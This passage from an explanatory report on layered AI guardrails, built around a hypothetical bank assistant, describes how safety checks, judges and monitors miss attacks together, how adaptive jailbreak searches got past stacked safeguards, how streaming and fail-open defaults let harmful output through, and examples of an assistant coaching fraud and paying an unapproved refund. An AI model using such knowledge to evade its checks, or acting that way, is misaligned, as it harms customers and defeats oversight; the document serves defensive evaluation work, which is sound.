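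A library inside the application can use any data the application has, including which passages came from search and which customer is logged in. But every development team has to install it. If one team at the bank builds a mortgage assistant and forgets the output check, nothing else catches the omission.

A gateway can apply one policy to every assistant at the bank, including those whose developers never thought about guardrails, but it checks only the traffic that passes through it. If the bank's refund software sits on the internal network and the assistant calls it directly, the approved refund never passes through a gateway for model calls. AWS closes this gap by routing tool calls through a gateway as well. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) describes checks on the input of every call to a tool, agent or model behind the gateway, alongside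 a separate system of permissions that sets what an agent may do.

Streaming can also let harmful answers get past a gateway. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, offers a gateway policy that returns an error in place of a harmful answer but doesn't moderate streamed answers. Portkey, another gateway, checks a streamed answer after the stream ends and reports the result without acting on it. If the bank's developers turned on streaming to make the assistant feel faster, they could disable its output guardrail without changing any safety settings.

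A guardrail deployment can combine features of a library and a gateway. *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes how Red Hat runs NeMo Guardrails as a network service with two entry points. The first checks a message, calls the model and checks the answer. The second only runs checks, and an application can send it retrieved pages or tool calls. This second entry point lets the bank apply one shared set of rules at every step, as long as each team remembers to call it.

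### Running a check beside the model

If the input check takes 300 milliseconds and the model takes two seconds, running the check first means a customer whose input passes waits 2.3 seconds. Starting both together cuts the wait to two seconds, and the application discards the answer if the check flags the input. The gateway LiteLLM offers both arrangements, along with checks after the model, as settings in *Bedrock Guardrails*.

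Running the input check and the model together wastes some model time on requests that the check then blocks, but not much if few requests are harmful. More seriously, a model with tools can act while the check is still running. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, input guardrails run beside the agent by default, and OpenAI warns that the agent may already have used tools by the time one triggers. If the bank's model sends the refund order after 250 milliseconds and the input check triggers after 300, the refund software may already have the order.

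The bank can keep responses fast by running the input check while the model searches and drafts, as long as the refund tool can't run until the check has finished. Redaction has to happen before the model receives the message, because the bank can't remove a card number from a message it has already sent.

### Checking an answer as it appears

Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing the words as the model writes them. An output check can wait for the whole answer, which gives it full context but leaves the customer looking at an empty screen. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes waiting as the default in the company's Guardrails library and warns that, with streaming on, violating text may appear briefly before a check triggers.

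NeMo Guardrails checks streamed text in chunks of 200 tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. Each check also includes the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk, which provide context for a sentence that spans the two. By default, the user gets each chunk before the check runs, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. Many customer-service answers are shorter than 200 tokens, so the customer could read an entire bad answer before the check began. The alternative setting holds each chunk until it passes, which is how Bedrock works by default, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. For Bedrock's agents, the default interval between checks is only 50 characters, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). That is eight to ten words, so a check may cover only half a sentence.

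Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, tried to combine early checks with enough context to judge. Their system puts the model's words into a hidden buffer until punctuation marks the end of a sentence. A guard model then judges the user's message together with the answer so far. While it does so, the main model writes the next sentence into the buffer. If the guard model approves, the user gets the first sentence, and the process repeats. With x as the user's message, y_i as the answer up to the end of sentence i, and η as the threshold, the system stops the answer at the first i for which

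p(unsafe | x, y_i) ≥ η.

Ordinary guard models are trained mainly on finished answers, so Yu and colleagues built a dataset of 62,000 full and partial conversations. They cut off unsafe answers most often around the sentence where harm first appears. On WildGuardTest, a public benchmark, a guard model trained only on whole answers detected 61% of unsafe answers within two sentences. Adding partial answers to the training data raised this to 89%.

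Across five benchmarks, including one from its own developers, SentGuard detected an average of 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two sentences. It wrongly flagged an average of 7.41% of safe answers, and 15.2% on the Safe-RLHF benchmark. A safe answer counts as wrongly flagged if the guard model flags it at any sentence, so a long answer has more chances to be flagged. At the average rate, the bank would cut off about 74,000 of every million good answers. The benchmarks contain many provocative questions, so the rate on questions about overdraft fees might be much lower, but the bank would have to measure it.

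On complete answers, SentGuard's average F1 was 88.7%, barely above the 88.5% of its best competitor, Qwen3Guard (F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct). SentGuard's advantage is that it flags harmful text early. This matters because the hidden buffer helps only if the guard model flags a harmful sentence as soon as it is complete. If the model needs another sentence first, the customer has already read the harmful one.

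The overlap saves a lot of time. An average answer in the test had 16 chunks of about ten tokens, and each check took 36 milliseconds. If the main model waited for each check, the answer would take 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds longer. With the overlap, only the last check adds a delay, as long as the main model takes more than 36 milliseconds to write each chunk. This is true at speeds up to 160 tokens a second, so the total delay stays at 36 milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second, the guard model falls slightly behind and the delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

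Yu and colleagues estimated these delays by replaying recorded answers, so the figures don't include queues at busy times. They also measure the delay at the end of the answer, which leaves out the wait for the first word. At 40 tokens a second, an unchecked stream shows its first word after about 25 milliseconds. With SentGuard, the user waits about 250 milliseconds for a complete ten-token sentence and another 36 for the check, a delay few bank customers would notice.

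### Cheap checks first

A cascade uses a fast check on everything and a slower, better one on whatever the fast check flags. Suppose the fast check takes 5 milliseconds and flags 5% of requests, and the slow one takes 400 milliseconds. The mean delay is

5 + 0.05 × 400 = 25 milliseconds.

The mean wait is 25 milliseconds, but 95% of customers wait 5 milliseconds and the rest wait 405. The cascade also lowers recall. If the fast check flags 90% of harmful requests and the slow check catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. Of 1,000 harmful requests, the fast check misses 100 and the slow check misses 45 of the remaining 900. A better slow check could catch only those 45, because the other 100 never reach it.

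To catch more harmful requests, the bank has to lower the fast check's threshold. If that raised the check's recall to 99% but made it flag 20% of all requests, the cascade would catch about 94% of harmful requests at a mean delay of 85 milliseconds.

In return for lower recall, the bank gets fewer false blocks, because both checks must object before the cascade blocks anything. In a million requests with 1,000 harmful ones, the fast check passes on 50,000, of which 49,100 are harmless. If the slow check wrongly blocks 1% of those, 491 honest customers are affected, compared with 9,990 if it had examined everyone. The 1% is optimistic, since the harmless messages that fool the fast check are probably harder than average. (A stack in which any single check can block has the opposite effect, and its false blocks accumulate.)

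In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built and measured a cascade called GuardChain. The first stage is a list of text patterns. The second is LightGBM, a decision-tree method that works mainly from word and character frequencies and runs on an ordinary processor. The third is Mamba-130M, a small language model that needs a GPU, the specialised processor behind most modern AI. One version leaves out the third stage and needs no GPU.

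In GuardChain, LightGBM gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1. It blocks prompts that score above 0.65, allows those below 0.35 and sends the uncertain ones in between to Mamba. The researchers tested the system on 5,924 prompts from collections it had trained on and 3,296 from collections that were new to LightGBM.

| Set-up | F1, familiar prompts | Mean delay, familiar prompts | F1, unfamiliar prompts |
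|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM alone | 0.968 | 49 ms | 0.412 |
| Mamba alone | 0.960 | 24 ms | 0.981 |
| Patterns and LightGBM | 0.909 | 32 ms | 0.435 |
| All three stages | 0.911 | 33 ms | 0.573 |

On familiar prompts, both cascades did worse than LightGBM alone. The pattern list decided about 18% of prompts before they reached LightGBM, and the lower score suggests that the list got many of them wrong. Only 1.9% of prompts reached Mamba, too few to make up the difference.

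LightGBM was often confidently wrong on unfamiliar prompts. Majhi and colleagues report that it rated 72% of the unfamiliar attacks so harmless that they skipped the GPU stage, but their other figures suggest a lower number. The 72%, or 2,307 attacks, matches everything that the version without a GPU missed, and the GPU stage caught 397 of those, so those 397 cannot have skipped it. About 60% of the attacks still got through all three stages. The danger for the bank is the same with either figure, because a cascade that passes on only uncertain cases gives no protection against an attack that the earlier stage has never learned to recognise.

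About 97% of these prompts are attacks, so a filter that blocked everything would score 0.985, slightly better than Mamba's own 0.981. Mamba's accuracy and recall imply that it wrongly blocked around 40 of the 100 harmless prompts, so the bank couldn't simply put it in front of every customer.

The three-stage cascade was cheaper than Mamba alone but also slower, because LightGBM takes twice as long as Mamba does on a GPU. Majhi and colleagues estimate that a million requests with unfamiliar prompts cost $3.58 with the cascade and $6.80 with Mamba alone. The difference of about $3 is far less than one improper £35 refund. The estimates assume that the servers are always busy. At the same prices, a GPU server that runs all month costs about $730 regardless of use, so a small bank would save a significant amount only with the version that has no GPU, which missed more unfamiliar attacks than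 the other options did.

### When a check times out

Sometimes a check crashes or takes too long, and the application has to handle the request without a verdict. A system fails open if it lets the request through, and fails closed if it stops the request.

OpenAI's Guardrails library fails open by default. If a check can't run, the library reports no violation and the request continues. A strict mode raises an error instead. OpenAI calls the default "fail-safe", which a reader could easily take to mean the opposite. OpenAI gives an invalid model name as an example of such a failure, so by default, a typo in the bank's configuration could disable a guardrail while the assistant appeared to work normally. The bank can test for this by breaking each check on purpose.

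Akka, a vendor of software for running AI agents, makes its required checks fail closed. It argues that a check that fails open would stop working under heavy load, when the bank needs it most. If 0.5% of requests time out at random, failing open lets about five of every 1,000 harmful requests through unchecked. But an attacker who can cause timeouts, by flooding the service or sending very long messages, can get all of his requests past the check.

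When a check on answers fails, whether the bank should send the answer unchecked depends on what it might reveal. If a customer asks about branch opening hours, the bank can reasonably send the answer and log the missed check. If the answer draws on account data, a fixed reply asking the customer to try again is safer. Failing closed on everything would mean that a ten-minute fault in one filter cut off every customer for ten minutes. In a cascade, the bank can be stricter when the slow check fails than when the fast one does, because only the few requests that have already raised suspicion reach the slow check, so blocking them affects few people.

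If the check on the tool call times out, the refund should wait. A delay means an honest customer gets her £35 a day late, whereas the bank may never recover money paid to a fraudster. The application can save the proposed payment and either rerun the check or send the case to a person. If the person doesn't respond either, the payment stays on hold. OpenAI recommends failing closed in that situation for cybersecurity work, and the same reasoning applies to money. Meanwhile, the assistant should tell the customer that her refund is under review, not that it's on its way. Once the check recovers, the application should release the saved payment, because asking the model to handle the request again could lead to a second refund.

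## Why good components can make a weak system

Suppose the bank's checks on the message, the retrieved page, the draft answer and the refund all did well in their component tests. Many people would conclude that the four together miss almost nothing. They would reason that each check catches some of the harmful requests and that the checks miss different ones, so a fraud that gets past one will probably fail at another.

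*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if the layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates. Four checks that each miss 10% of frauds would together miss one in 10,000.

Testing each filter separately shows how much it misses, but not whether the filters miss the same things. Two filters with 90% recall could together miss 10% of frauds, if they miss the same ones, or none, if they miss different ones. To find out, the bank has to run the same frauds through both filters and compare which ones each missed.

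### How correlation changes the miss rate

If two checks miss a share p₁ and a share p₂ of harmful inputs, the share that both miss is

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses this formula to analyse stacks. The first term, p₁p₂, is the rate at which both checks would miss if their misses were independent. The second term corrects that rate using r, the correlation between the two checks' misses. When r is 0, a miss by one check makes a miss by the other no more or less likely. The formula rearranges the standard definition of correlation, so it holds for any two checks that judge the same input.

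Suppose the bank's input filter misses 20% of frauds and its check on the refund tool misses 10%. Under independence, both miss 2%. If r is 0.5, the joint miss rate is

0.02 + 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.02 + 0.06 = 8%.

Of 1,000 frauds, 80 now get through instead of 20. The tool check alone would have let through 100, so adding the input filter stops only 20 more frauds instead of the 80 the bank expected.

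The correlation in this example can't exceed about 0.67, because the tool check misses only 10% of frauds and so at most 10% can get past both checks. At that maximum the input filter adds nothing, so a buyer who reads 0.67 as "two-thirds of the way to complete overlap" would be badly wrong.

Filters from different vendors can have correlated failures even if they share no code or training data. Suppose 90% of fraudulent messages are in English and 10% in Welsh, and two filters each miss 5% of the English ones and 85% of the Welsh ones. Within each language, their misses are independent. Each filter misses 13% of all fraudulent messages, so if their misses were also independent overall, both would miss the same message 1.7% of the time. They actually do so about 7.5% of the time, almost always in Welsh, because the Welsh messages are hard for both filters. Eckhardt and Lee proved in 1985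 that differences in difficulty between inputs are enough to make independently written programs fail together.

### A second judge or a list of rules

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks on an AI agent's tool calls miss the same cases. The test set had 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. One check was a list of 174 text patterns, and the other four were general-purpose LLMs that judged each action. These are the results for two of the pairs:

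| Pair | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule list and an LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two LLM judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The formula puts the correlation between the two judges at about 0.43. For the rule list and the judge, it is close to zero.

Yang also converts each result into the number of independent layers that would perform as well. If g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, that number is

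n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g).

For the two judges, this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. All pairs of judges fell between 1.2 and 1.6, while pairs of the rule list and a judge fell between 1.8 and 2.1. Pairing a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek with the others gave 1.3 to 1.4, barely more than pairs from a single vendor. A bank that pays for a second LLM judge therefore gains the equivalent of perhaps a third of an independent check.

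A check's miss rate was a poor guide to how much it would improve the stack. When Yang added cloud computing rules to the rule list, the list missed at least a fifth fewer dangerous actions. But the stack did no better, because any three of the judges already stopped all the extra actions the list now caught. A vendor could truthfully advertise an improvement like this even if it gave the bank no benefit.

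The comparison also depends on what happens to doubtful cases. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. That judge misses 1.4% of dangerous actions, the lowest rate of the four, if a person stops all 47, and 9.8% if nobody reviews them. Yang took each possible set of three judges and added either the rule list or the remaining judge. With referrals counted as catches, the rule list caught 31 cases that the sets of three had missed, and the remaining judge caught 21. With referrals counted as misses, the rule list caught 86 and the remaining judge caught 22.

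The rule list had some advantages in this test because it came from Yang's own project, which had tuned it on one of the three collections of actions and patched it after failures on another. On the third collection, which covered cloud systems, the original list missed 53% of the dangerous actions. Even if two checks fail independently, one that misses half of the dangerous actions will let through about half of those the other misses. On a collection from another team, where every check missed most cases, the pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Yang concludes that the tests detected no correlation between the rules and the judges on the main collections but did not establish independence.

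None of the test actions came from an attacker who was adapting to the checks. An attacker who knows the 174 patterns can write an action that matches none of them, then concentrate on getting it past the judge.

Still, the result supports a design that engineers reached through different reasoning. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends surrounding an AI component with guards, and those guards with simpler ones, until the last guard is conventional software that engineers can fully understand. For the bank, that means backing up its LLM judge with a daily refund limit in the payment system before paying for another judge.

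### False blocks add up

In most stacks any check can stop a request by itself. If five checks each block 1% of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent, the share of harmless requests that the stack blocks is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%.

In the earlier example of a million requests, that is about 49,000 false blocks instead of 9,990. To keep the total false block rate at 1%, the bank would have to limit each check to about 0.2%, which would usually lower recall somewhat.

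Overlap helps with false blocks. If all five checks flagged the same harmless requests, the total would stay at 1%. The bank would like its checks to miss different frauds but to make the same mistakes about honest customers, and it has no easy way to get both. (A cascade avoids the build-up, but with lower recall.)

The bank can combine the two calculations to work out how many more harmless requests an extra check blocks for each additional fraud it stops. Suppose the bank already has the tool check that misses 10% of frauds, and it adds the input filter that misses 20% and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests. In a million requests with 1,000 frauds, the filter blocks about 9,890 more harmless requests. If the misses are independent, it also stops 80 more frauds, which is about 124 harmless requests blocked per fraud. If r is 0.5, it stops only 20 more, which is about 495 per fraud.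 The filter's component test would not show this difference, because its recall and false-block rate are the same in both cases.

### Seven safeguards around two older models

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a larger stack against adaptive attacks. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023 with weak safety training, then repeated the tests on Llama 2 7B, which refuses far more readily.

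The seven safeguards include more than guardrails. One is an eight-billion-parameter guard model that checks both the prompt and the answer. A likelihood filter looks for text to which the model assigns a low probability, and an anomaly filter looks for odd strings of characters. Two probes, which are simple classifiers, read the model's internal activity, one at a middle layer and one at an early layer. A system prompt encourages the model to refuse. A perturbation vote scrambles some characters in four copies of the prompt, runs the model on each and follows the majority.

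The main attack was an automated search that knew which safeguard it faced. For each of 100 harmful requests, it tried a median of 720 candidate prompts and submitted the best. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it three times, so each success rate is a share of 300 attempts. In a second attack, an LLM read the target's replies and rewrote its own prompts, with a median of only 24 candidates per request. These are the results on Vicuna:

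| Safeguard | Success of the main attack | Success of the second attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Perturbation vote | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| System prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |

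The automated grader's errors make the small differences in this table unreliable, but they are far too few to explain the gap between 3% and 74%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that people often treat as one: whether the same harmful requests succeed against each safeguard when the attacker writes a separate prompt for each, whether two safeguards miss the same prompt, and how often an attacker beats the whole system. The answers can differ. For example, a fraudster might have one wording that gets past the bank's input filter and another that gets past its tool check, but he gets no money unless a single wording gets past both.

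#### The same requests

For pairs of safeguards other than the guard model, the correlation between the requests that succeeded was 0.49 to 0.65, which is not strong evidence of shared blind spots. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly on Vicuna with no safeguards, the correlation between runs was 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded that by more than 0.026, which is well within the noise.

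Much of the agreement between the safeguards arises because some harmful answers are easy to get out of Vicuna and others are hard, whichever safeguards are used. Adjusting for this difference in difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation. The safeguards weren't independent, but the experiment provides no evidence that any particular pairing was responsible.

#### The same prompts

The formula for joint misses applies to this second question. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from their searches and ran each one through every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of 1.0 because neither blocked any prompts, so the result in both cases was whatever Vicuna did. It was not because they had made the same subtle errors. The anomaly filter blocked seven prompts, the middle-layer probe 30 and the guard model 786.

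Running the bare model on the same prompts exposes safeguards that do nothing, and Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend it for any test of this kind. It can also expose a safeguard that blocks many prompts but stops few attacks that would have succeeded. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, which a dashboard at the bank would report as 64% of attacks blocked. Yet the set of successful attacks hardly changed, because Llama 2 would have refused nearly all of those prompts anyway.

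#### The assembled system

The main attack got past all seven safeguards together in 2% of attempts and past the guard model alone in 3%, a difference too small to mean anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also attacked the stack without the guard model. The remaining six safeguards let through 57% of attempts. The best of them, the perturbation vote, had let through 65% by itself, so adding the other five lowered that by about eight points. None of the four pairs they tested did better than its stronger member alone.

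They used the separate tests to predict these figures, counting a request as successful only if it had succeeded against every safeguard individually. This method overestimated the stack's safety. It predicted 47% for the six safeguards, ten points below the measured rate, and 1% on Llama 2, where the measured rate was 6%.

Chance in the search may explain much of the gap that Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute to interactions between safeguards. The search is partly random, so it fails on some requests through bad luck, and those requests differ from run to run. Counting only the requests that succeeded every time excludes all of them. For two runs against bare Vicuna, with a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62, the formula gives an overlap of 67%. The predicted rate for the two probes, which blocked nothing under this attack, was also 67%, but the measured rate for the pair was 75%.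 This kind of prediction is therefore too optimistic even when the safeguards do nothing. Whatever the cause of the gap, the bank can't get a reliable figure for the stack by combining separate attack results.

The evidence for interactions is much better on harmless requests, where the tests involved no search and so luck couldn't explain the results. Alotaibi and Ahmed used 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones. In separate tests, at least one safeguard refused 60 of them, so the predicted refusal rate for the full stack was 60%. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that every safeguard had passed on its own. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, the predicted rate was 90%, and the stack refused all but two.

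The likely cause is that some of the safeguards change what the others work on. The system prompt changes the model's context, and the perturbation vote gives the model slightly garbled copies of the question. A model that answers a garbled question, and also answers a clean question under a cautious system prompt, may refuse a garbled question under that prompt. The bank could create the same problem by redacting account numbers from a message and then asking a guard model whether the customer is hiding something.

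These prompts were meant to look suspicious, so the refusal rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary questions, such as those about overdraft fees, would be refused. The rates still differ greatly between configurations. Under the main attack, the guard model alone allowed 3% of attacks and refused 26% of these harmless prompts, while the full stack allowed 2% and refused 83%.

#### A different attack

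Despite those figures, it would be a mistake for the bank to keep only the guard model. The second attack succeeded against it in 19% of attempts, more than six times as often as the main attack, with a thirtieth of the search effort. The main attack surrounded the harmful request with extra sentences, which the guard model detected as a jailbreak. The second attack reworded the request itself until the guard model accepted it.

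These attempts don't show that the guard model helped. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of them failed, but 78% also failed against bare Vicuna, and the difference is within the margin of error. The system prompt, which had done nothing against the main attack, held the second attack's success rate to 7%. A bank that had tested with only the main attack would have removed the system prompt, the safeguard that worked best against the second.

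This is a good argument for having layers, although the study it comes from could easily be cited against them. Correlation reduces what an extra check adds, but the check still helps whenever it stops something the others let through. In the earlier example with r at 0.5, the second check cut the frauds that got through from 100 to 80. Combining the six weaker safeguards also lowered the success of the main attack. However, the study does undermine the habit of calculating a stack's strength from the strengths of its parts.

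Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested only single-message jailbreaks, without tools, retrieved documents or prompt injection, on two models that were three years old. They set the two filters and two probes to block only 1% of ordinary instructions, and at that setting all four rarely triggered on Vicuna under the main attack. The stack had no safeguard like the bank's refund limit. The method also works best on weak safeguards, because a safeguard that almost never fails produces too few failures to measure correlations. On Llama 2, the full stack stopped all 300 attempts but also refused every harmless prompt.

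Stacks built on stronger guardrails can fail too. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tested a pipeline of input and output classifiers on a set of catastrophic requests. The pipeline cut the success rate of earlier attacks to 0%, but an attack aimed at the pipeline succeeded 71% of the time.

### Updates that fail only together

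A stack can also become unsafe even when every check catches everything it was supposed to catch. Bloomfield and Rushby write that complex systems often fail because components that each meet their requirements interact in a way nobody anticipated. Their examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX.

Suppose the bank makes three changes to its assistant in one month. It adds a memory feature that stores customers' preferences, and one customer's record now reads "happy to accept a refund". It adds a line to the system prompt instructing the model not to ask again for consent that a customer has already given. It also changes the refund calculator, which previously only worked out amounts, so that it can pay them. The customer then asks how much she would get back if she disputed a £35 fee. The assistant works out the amount, treats the stored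 note as consent and pays a refund that nobody has approved.

If the bank removes any one of the changes, the problem disappears. The assistant asks the customer before paying if either the stored note or the new line in the prompt is missing, and it can't pay at all without the new ability. The bank could therefore test each change alone, and then every pair, and find nothing wrong.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for such failures in agents that update their own memory, prompts, skills and tools. No attacker was involved. For each pair of updates, they ran the same task with neither update, with each one alone and with both. They analyzed a pair only if the original agent was safe and each update alone was both safe and useful. For three updates, they ran all eight combinations and required every one except the full set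 of three to pass. They also inspected the tool calls to confirm that the failure came from the combination.

| Benchmark | Pairs that failed | Sets of three that failed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 22 of 157 | 15 of 138 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 | Too few to test |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 | 3 of 578 |

Any test that stopped at pairs would have missed the 18 failures in the last column. But they don't show how common such failures are, and Zhang and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate that. The AgentDojo cases all came from variations on one task, in which a customer asks the agent to calculate a refund. They also drew on only one memory update, nine prompt updates and one tool update, so all 15 failing sets of three contained the same memory and tool updates. Those 15 failures may come from one or two faults that kept recurring.

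One such fault is enough reason for the bank to run its end-to-end tests on the exact combination it is about to release, even if every change in it has already passed. If the bank approves a new system prompt by testing it with last month's tools, the approval doesn't cover this month's tools. The bank should also run each version several times, because a single failure or success may be due to chance.

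Testing every combination is impractical. With three types of component and n versions of each, there are 3n² + n³ combinations that draw on at least two types. Ten versions of each give 1,300 combinations, and adding one more version of a single component creates another 120. The bank can ignore most of these because only one system prompt is live at a time. It can't rule out old stored memories and policy pages in the same way, because they accumulate and stay available. A note saved in March may do no harm until a customer asks a particular question in June, after the refund tool has changed.

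A release test misses such a combination if none of its test questions brings the components together. When Zhang and colleagues applied an existing method that re-evaluates the whole agent after each update, it let through six of the 22 failing AgentDojo pairs. Checking every action just before it took effect let through only one. Their own monitor keeps a map of which components might interact and checks an action only when all the parts of a suspect combination are active. It let through two failures while checking about a third of the actions, and it added 33 seconds per task, compared with 104 for checking every action.

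These results overstate how well the checks work, because the checker applied the benchmark's own definition of a violation. The bank doesn't have such a definition for every harm its assistant might cause. But a check at the refund tool can compare the £35 with the bank's record of approved refunds and stop the payment, whichever memory, prompt or update led to it.

Some updates reach the bank without anyone there making them. During Yang's study, one of the judges was supposed to be Claude Opus 5, but the service used the older Claude Opus 4.8 for 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was the model name recorded with each call. Versions can behave very differently as judges. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged four of the 379 harmless ones, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 and wrongly flagged 76. Part of that difference came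 from how Yang delivered the cases, since an earlier run recorded as Sonnet 4.6 had missed 38 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged only six harmless ones.

The miss rates changed a lot between versions and runs, but the pattern of overlap did not. In every set of judges for which Yang measured overlap, the LLM judges tended to miss the same actions, and the rule list mostly missed different ones. The bank can therefore rely on this pattern for longer than on the miss rates when it chooses which kinds of check to combine. It should treat each miss rate as specific to one model version, and record the version in every trace so that it knows when to measure again.

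## Deciding what counts as a failure: automated graders and human reviewers

In one of the bank's tests, a customer asks for a refund of an overdraft fee. The assistant refuses, then adds that staff usually agree if a customer says the fee left her unable to buy food. No money moves, so a script that checks the payment records marks the test as a pass. A fraud manager marks it as a failure because the assistant has told the customer what false claim to make. If many answers are like this one, the bank could report an attack success rate of 2% or 20%, depending on the grader.

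### Four kinds of grader

A fixed rule works best when a failure leaves a record. The bank can compare every completed refund with the fees the customer paid, and this check costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result each time. Rules work poorly when the result depends on what an answer means. IMDA warns that they miss paraphrases and alternate spellings, and a rule that looks for the words "I can't refund" would count the coaching answer as a safe refusal.

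An LLM judge is a general-purpose model that receives the request, the answer and a written list of criteria. It can detect the coaching if the criteria cover it. IMDA cautions that an LLM judge's verdicts can change between runs and that it may favour longer answers.

A fine-tuned judge is a model with extra training on labelled examples of one type of failure. Guard models often serve as fine-tuned judges. According to IMDA, these judges are more consistent but may not generalise beyond what they were built to assess. A judge trained on threats and sexual content would pass the coaching answer, which contains neither.

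A human expert can know facts that the transcript leaves out. The bank's complaints manager might know that the bank waives fees for customers in hardship, which would make the assistant's remark accurate and the fault much smaller. But she can't read thousands of answers. IMDA says automated graders should supplement expert judgement, and experts should check a sample of the results. The bank might use rules to grade payments and an LLM judge to grade wording, and have the complaints manager check some of both.

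### From 3% to 53% on the same answers

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) ran four graders on 596 answers from various models to harmful requests. Three people had labelled each answer, and about 270 answers (45%) were harmful by majority vote. In the table, recall is again the share of harmful answers caught, and precision is the share of flags that were correct. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

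| Grader | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier (fine-tuned) | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (LLM judge) | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (LLM judge) | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (LLM judge) | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

A vendor that replaced the fine-tuned classifier with the smallest model could cut its reported attack success rate from 53% to 3% without changing its product.

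If the bank knows its grader's precision and recall, it can correct the reported rate:

true rate = reported rate × precision / recall.

Gao suggests multiplying by precision alone, which corrects for false alarms but not for misses. For the fine-tuned classifier this gives 44%, close to the human figure, because that classifier misses so little. For Qwen2.5-7B, whose figure is already far too low, it would lower the figure slightly further.

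Neither correction carries over to a test with a different share of harmful answers. The fine-tuned classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless answers. If only 5% of the bank's answers were harmful, the classifier would flag nearly all of those and 16% of the rest, so the bank would report a failure rate of about 20%. Multiplying that rate by 0.835 would only reduce it to 17%. So the bank has to measure its grader's precision on its own outputs.

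Gao's LLM judges were small, and Gao did not tune their instructions. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave the same 900 answers to eight graders, some much larger than Gao's. The share each grader labelled as compliance with a harmful request ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Without three small models, the range was 12.2% to 24.8%, so even the better graders could differ by a factor of two.

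The small models failed in a consistent way. Bin Safi's graders had to label each answer as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish, and an answer that retreated into fiction without giving any harmful detail counted as an evasion. Many of the attacks asked for harmful instructions inside a story, and the small models tended to label the resulting stories as evasions even when they contained the instructions. On a second set of 900 answers, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the reference grader 78% of the time but never labelled an answer as compliance, although the reference grader had found 128 such answers. The agreement was high because about 72% of the answers were refusals, which are easy to recognise. Bin Safi recommends the free check of printing how many answers the grader put in each category. If the bank saw no compliance and about 180 evasions, it would know to read some of those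 evasions.

Attacks can also distort answers in ways that make them harder for automated graders to judge correctly. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers to attacks, all of which one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. (The paper gives 78% as the harmful share, but its counts and its description of the scores suggest that 78% is the share rated not harmful.) On a balanced subset, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. They included the HarmBench classifier, which had been right 90% of the time on Gao's set.

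The coin-toss comparison somewhat understates the judges' accuracy across all answers, because the researchers collected labels only for flagged answers, which excluded most of the plain refusals. But the flagged answers are the ones that determine an attack success rate. Nearly all the judges also sometimes agreed on the wrong label, so the bank can't replace human labels with a vote among several judges.

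False alarms matter more when an attacker makes many attempts. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, and the bank counts a request as broken if any of 100 wordings gets a flag. Then about 63% of requests will look broken (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) even if the assistant never gave a harmful answer. Schwinn and colleagues tested one attack that made up to 10,000 attempts per request. Its reported success rate was the highest in one comparison, but the lowest after they corrected for false alarms.

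### Agreement beyond chance

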